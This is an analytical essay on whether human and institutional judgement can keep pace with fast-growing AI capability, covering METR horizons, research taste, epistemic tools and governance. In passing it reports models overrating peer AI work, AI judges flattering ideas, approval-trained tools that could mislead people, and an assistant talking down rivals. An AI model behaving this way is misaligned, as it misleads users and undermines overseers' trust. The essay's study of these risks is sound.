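It is harder to say whether the trend will last. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and at that rate they would grow only about sixfold in 18 months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and that her guess looked much too low. But the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though the newer tasks make the two figures hard to compare.

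AI may also speed up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic and found a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate research, accepts the twofold figure in *Updates from METR report* (2026) and now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could prevent a runaway acceleration.

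### What the 32 leaves out

A horizon 32 times longer does not make a model 32 times more powerful, let alone 32 times more dangerous. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Going from one hour to two may matter more or less than going from 100 to 200, and we cannot tell which from the doubling time.

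Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the results showed that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times higher.

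Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index. Staff may also save their awkward jobs for the AI. It is harder to dismiss Naam's finding that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that finding is right, governments have more time than the 3.6-month figure suggests.

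A rule can still be useful even if models have improved while officials were writing it. For example, a requirement to let independent inspectors examine any new model before release would still apply after 18 months, provided the inspectors had kept up with the technology. A rule that names particular models or tests may be useless by then.

### Why judgement may lag

Training works best when developers can quickly find out whether an answer was right. A computer that tests one program a minute gets more than 500,000 results in a year, while a government that waits four years to judge an economic policy gets one result in that time and may never learn what would have happened without the policy.

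Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, fears that AI will progress unevenly. In a comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that it can become superhuman where developers have plenty of data or feedback, as in games, mathematics and coding, but will lag in philosophy and long-term strategy. Similarly, one reader of Forethought's essay on the good and bad effects of AI on knowledge found that AI could not reliably tell whether a paper in a field the reader didn't know had reached reasonable conclusions, and seemed hardly to be improving at it. Unfortunately, feedback on persuasion is plentiful, as it is for coding, because researchers can measure within minutes whether a message changed somebody's opinion.

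METR's report supports the argument up to a point. When researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. According to Antipov, the models kept proposing tests with automatically checkable answers, even when asked for something else. They also overrated work by models as good as themselves or better. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored some of GPT-6 Astra's work an average of 0.2 higher than a human expert did.

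But AI judgement is improving. A year earlier, every model METR tested was "clearly below the bar" for designing tests, and Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". When METR had models assess critiques of philosophical arguments, the best did better than the estimated level of agreement among experts who had spent five minutes on each, though no public model matched experts who had spent 15 minutes. There are too few such tasks to measure a trend, so there is no doubling time for judgement to compare with 3.6 months. METR's Matt Putz expects the trend to remain difficult to measure.

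### Solving a problem and choosing one

AI safety research shows the contrast within a single field. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Each fault had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again.

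Choosing which research is worth doing has no such score. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals that experts had already compared. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance but clearly worse than a person. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one below it.

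The experts can also be wrong, so a model might disagree with them because it is right, and nobody can currently tell when that is the case. Still, the newer models, which are far better at coding, showed no sign of having also learned the experts' judgement.

The agents' success is still good news for judgement. Sycophancy was once a vague complaint, but after people found ways to measure it, AI could help to fix it. The same may happen with other parts of judgement, such as knowing when to say "I don't know".

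Developers can also train models on human judgements. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate research ideas that AI had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Language models used as judges predicted these ratings poorly. They rated nearly every idea as fairly good, and AI's ideas as more novel than the scientists' own. But a small model trained on the scientists' ratings agreed with the scientists more than human reviewers agreed with each other.

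This is the best evidence that AI can learn judgement where answers don't come quickly. But it took 25,139 sets of ratings from thousands of scientists, and the model learned the scientists' preferences, including one for safe, familiar ideas over novel ones. AI's ideas also scored lowest in the social sciences, which are closest to the questions governments face.

### Could developers train for wisdom directly?

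*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI most lacks metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. It defines wisdom as the ability to solve problems that calculation cannot settle because people's values conflict, the odds are unknown or the situation is too new.

Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a leading heart specialist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Two reasonable rules, "trust your judgement" and "trust whoever knows more", conflict, and she needs wisdom to choose between them for this patient. They break this down into three processes: looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting rules, and checking that the resulting decision makes sense. Current models often do badly at the first, inventing an answer when they should admit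 ignorance. Johnson and colleagues suggest designing tests of wisdom, training models in wise reasoning and changing their design.

Developers can already train some of this, since they can check a model's confidence against its forecasting record. It is harder to score how fairly a model weighs a family quarrel. If raters reward answers that sound humble, a model may learn to add "I could be wrong" to everything, including answers that warrant confidence. A reader who replied to the complaint about Forethought's essay was more optimistic, arguing that language models lag in metacognition but are improving, and that researchers are trying several ways to strengthen it.

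Wei Dai's comment raises the possibility that a way to teach AI philosophy from a few good examples would also work for almost any other subject. If it did, AI would become much more powerful in general, and the gap between its power and its judgement might be as wide as before.

### How judgement might catch up

The automation that makes AI more powerful also gives some reason for hope, because funders could use it to build better tools for finding the truth. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an early measurement of how much a newer model can speed up work. Researchers randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot, and it used the kind of task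 AI does best, with success measured by a clock, but it is still relevant because much of the work of building a fact-checker is also programming.

People may only need better judgement about the most important dangers. A Forethought essay attributes most of the risk of AI seizing power to "unforced errors", because the vast majority of powerful people don't want it to happen but many underestimate the danger. Its author would more than halve his estimate of the risk if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about it. A tool that helped a few hundred officials and executives judge this danger correctly could therefore do a lot of good, even if the public kept believing conspiracy theories. This is his personal estimate, and it assumes that people who see the danger will act on it.

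Early gains could also feed later ones, but that process runs partly at human speed. Suppose a tool takes six months to build and 30 months to win the trust of the officials it is for. If AI makes the building ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to

$$\frac{6}{10} + 30 = 30.6 \text{ months}$$

which saves only 15%. Even instant building could save no more than six months.

### What would hold the tools back?

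Forethought expects three bottlenecks as research becomes automated, the first of which is computing power. Automated researchers need it to think, run experiments and perhaps train specialised models, so the best tools may belong to whoever has the most money. A good misinformation tracker now needs editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have. If it comes to need mainly computing power, a propagandist can buy that as easily as a newspaper can. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that poorer organisations with better motives test everyone's tools and publish the results, which costs much less than building rival tools.

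Adoption and trust are another bottleneck, and the arithmetic above suggests they may be the tightest. People can start working on both early by putting imperfect versions of the tools into use, so that users get to know them and report their faults. This could attach people to a mediocre product, but Forethought answers that some tool will get the early advantage anyway, so people who worry about misplaced trust should not leave it to others.

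The hardest bottleneck is the lack of ground truth, a reliable way to tell whether an answer was good. Forecasting is the easiest of these tools to improve because it has one. For other questions, people can judge the answers, but their work becomes relatively more expensive as AI makes the rest of the process cheaper. Forethought therefore recommends collecting data now that takes human time to produce, such as examples of wise decisions or recordings of how researchers argue about a problem. It also suggests training models only on writing from before a certain date, so that researchers can test forecasting methods on later events the models don't know about, instead of waiting for new events to happen.

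### Tools that mislead, and trust that sticks

Forethought's first main worry is that a powerful AI tool could lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. This can happen even if no one intends to deceive, because training AI on people's approval rewards explanations they find satisfying, and a more capable system will make more satisfying mistakes. Forethought's gravest example is whether digital minds are conscious. If AI persuaded people of the wrong answer, humanity might hand the future to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat vast numbers of machines that do feel.

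An AI that checks another AI also needs a standard to judge by, so using one does not remove the problem. Suppose 5% of a system's judgements are wrong and it trains its successor. If each generation removes half of the errors it inherits and adds errors in 1% of judgements, the error rate settles at 2%. If errors instead become a fifth more common with each generation, the rate passes 30% after ten generations. On questions with no known answers, the people in charge would struggle to tell whether the error rate was falling or rising.

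The other danger is that users' trust in one tool becomes permanent. If a popular assistant recommends itself as well as sources, and its users judge rival tools partly by asking it about them, a better rival may never be judged fairly. Forethought thinks this is more likely to result from ordinary commercial incentives, which would lead a mediocre early product to talk down its competitors, than from a deliberate plan for political gain. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, with records of how they reached their answers, so that people who disagree about which tool to trust have evidence to examine.

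The two dangers are worst together, because experts might eventually discover that a tool had been misleading people, and find that the public trusted the tool more than it trusted them. Good judgement would spread fastest if people relied on one good tool, but it is safer to keep several in use and make switching easy. Some loss of speed seems worth accepting, because people are so bad at judging claims they cannot check.

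### Can governments move in time?

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how fast international institutions were moving in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

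Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). A year is very fast for the UN. But if countries met the target and METR's trend held, AI time horizons would still grow tenfold before the framework was ready, and putting it into practice would take longer.

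The Paris Call took the quicker route by leaving out the governments and some of the companies that matter most. A framework that includes the United States and China would be far more useful, but each extra party with different interests is likely to slow the talks. Past laws give little reason to expect a quick agreement. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had barely considered.

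Governments can act much faster with powers they already have, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use. But a quick decision by a few officials is not necessarily wise, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. A better way to act quickly may be to agree in advance on how a rule will change. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement could similarly require stronger safeguards whenever a model passes certain tests, though someone would have to keep the tests up to date.

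### Slowing AI instead

If judgement cannot improve fast enough, people could slow the growth of AI's power. The table shows how much AI time horizons would grow before governments agreed on a rule, at the pace METR reports and at half that pace.

| Time needed to agree on a rule | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.2 times |
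| 9 months | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |

Halving the pace of AI would help governments keep up as much as doubling their own speed would. Slowing AI may be easier, because only a few companies build the leading models, whereas speeding up government would mean changing how thousands of officials, judges and legislators work.

Slower AI development also wouldn't have to delay the tools that improve judgement. Forethought thinks many of them would work with existing models, so people could keep building and testing them while the development of more powerful models slowed. Trust in the tools would have time to grow, and researchers could find out whether an early tool was misleading people before many people depended on it.

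A common objection to a slowdown is that only careful people would join it, which would make the reckless more likely to win. Tomasik himself warns against such a slowdown. But a decade before today's chatbots, he guessed that if the United States slowed its technology and China did not, the harm would be small compared with the benefit of slower progress worldwide, because most technology crosses borders and America sets the pace in military technology. That guess looks less safe now that China builds some of the best openly available models. A slowdown that both countries could verify would answer the objection, but the technology for checking each other's computers without revealing secrets is still mostly at the rough design stage.

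Waiting is also dangerous. Relations between the great powers could get worse, and a government that expects war may build AI less carefully than it would today. People would also wait longer for whatever medical advances faster AI would have brought, and some would die in the meantime. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to improve judgement. If companies spent two more years just improving their products and governments just held more summits, institutions would not become much wiser.

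These drawbacks are a stronger argument against stopping AI for decades than against slowing it for a year or two while inspectors and tests catch up. The case for a short delay is strongest if AI is close to doing AI research by itself, because its power might then grow faster than any committee could follow. The case is weaker if Naam is right that AI's real-world ability is growing much more slowly than its benchmark scores.

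*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI advisers with good judgement might eventually also recognise an uncontrolled acceleration as dangerous and recommend against it, an idea it connects with Wei Dai's work. For that to help, AI would have to become good at strategy, one of the fields in which Dai expects it to lag, before it became good enough at research to cause the acceleration. The companies in the race would also have to take the advice.
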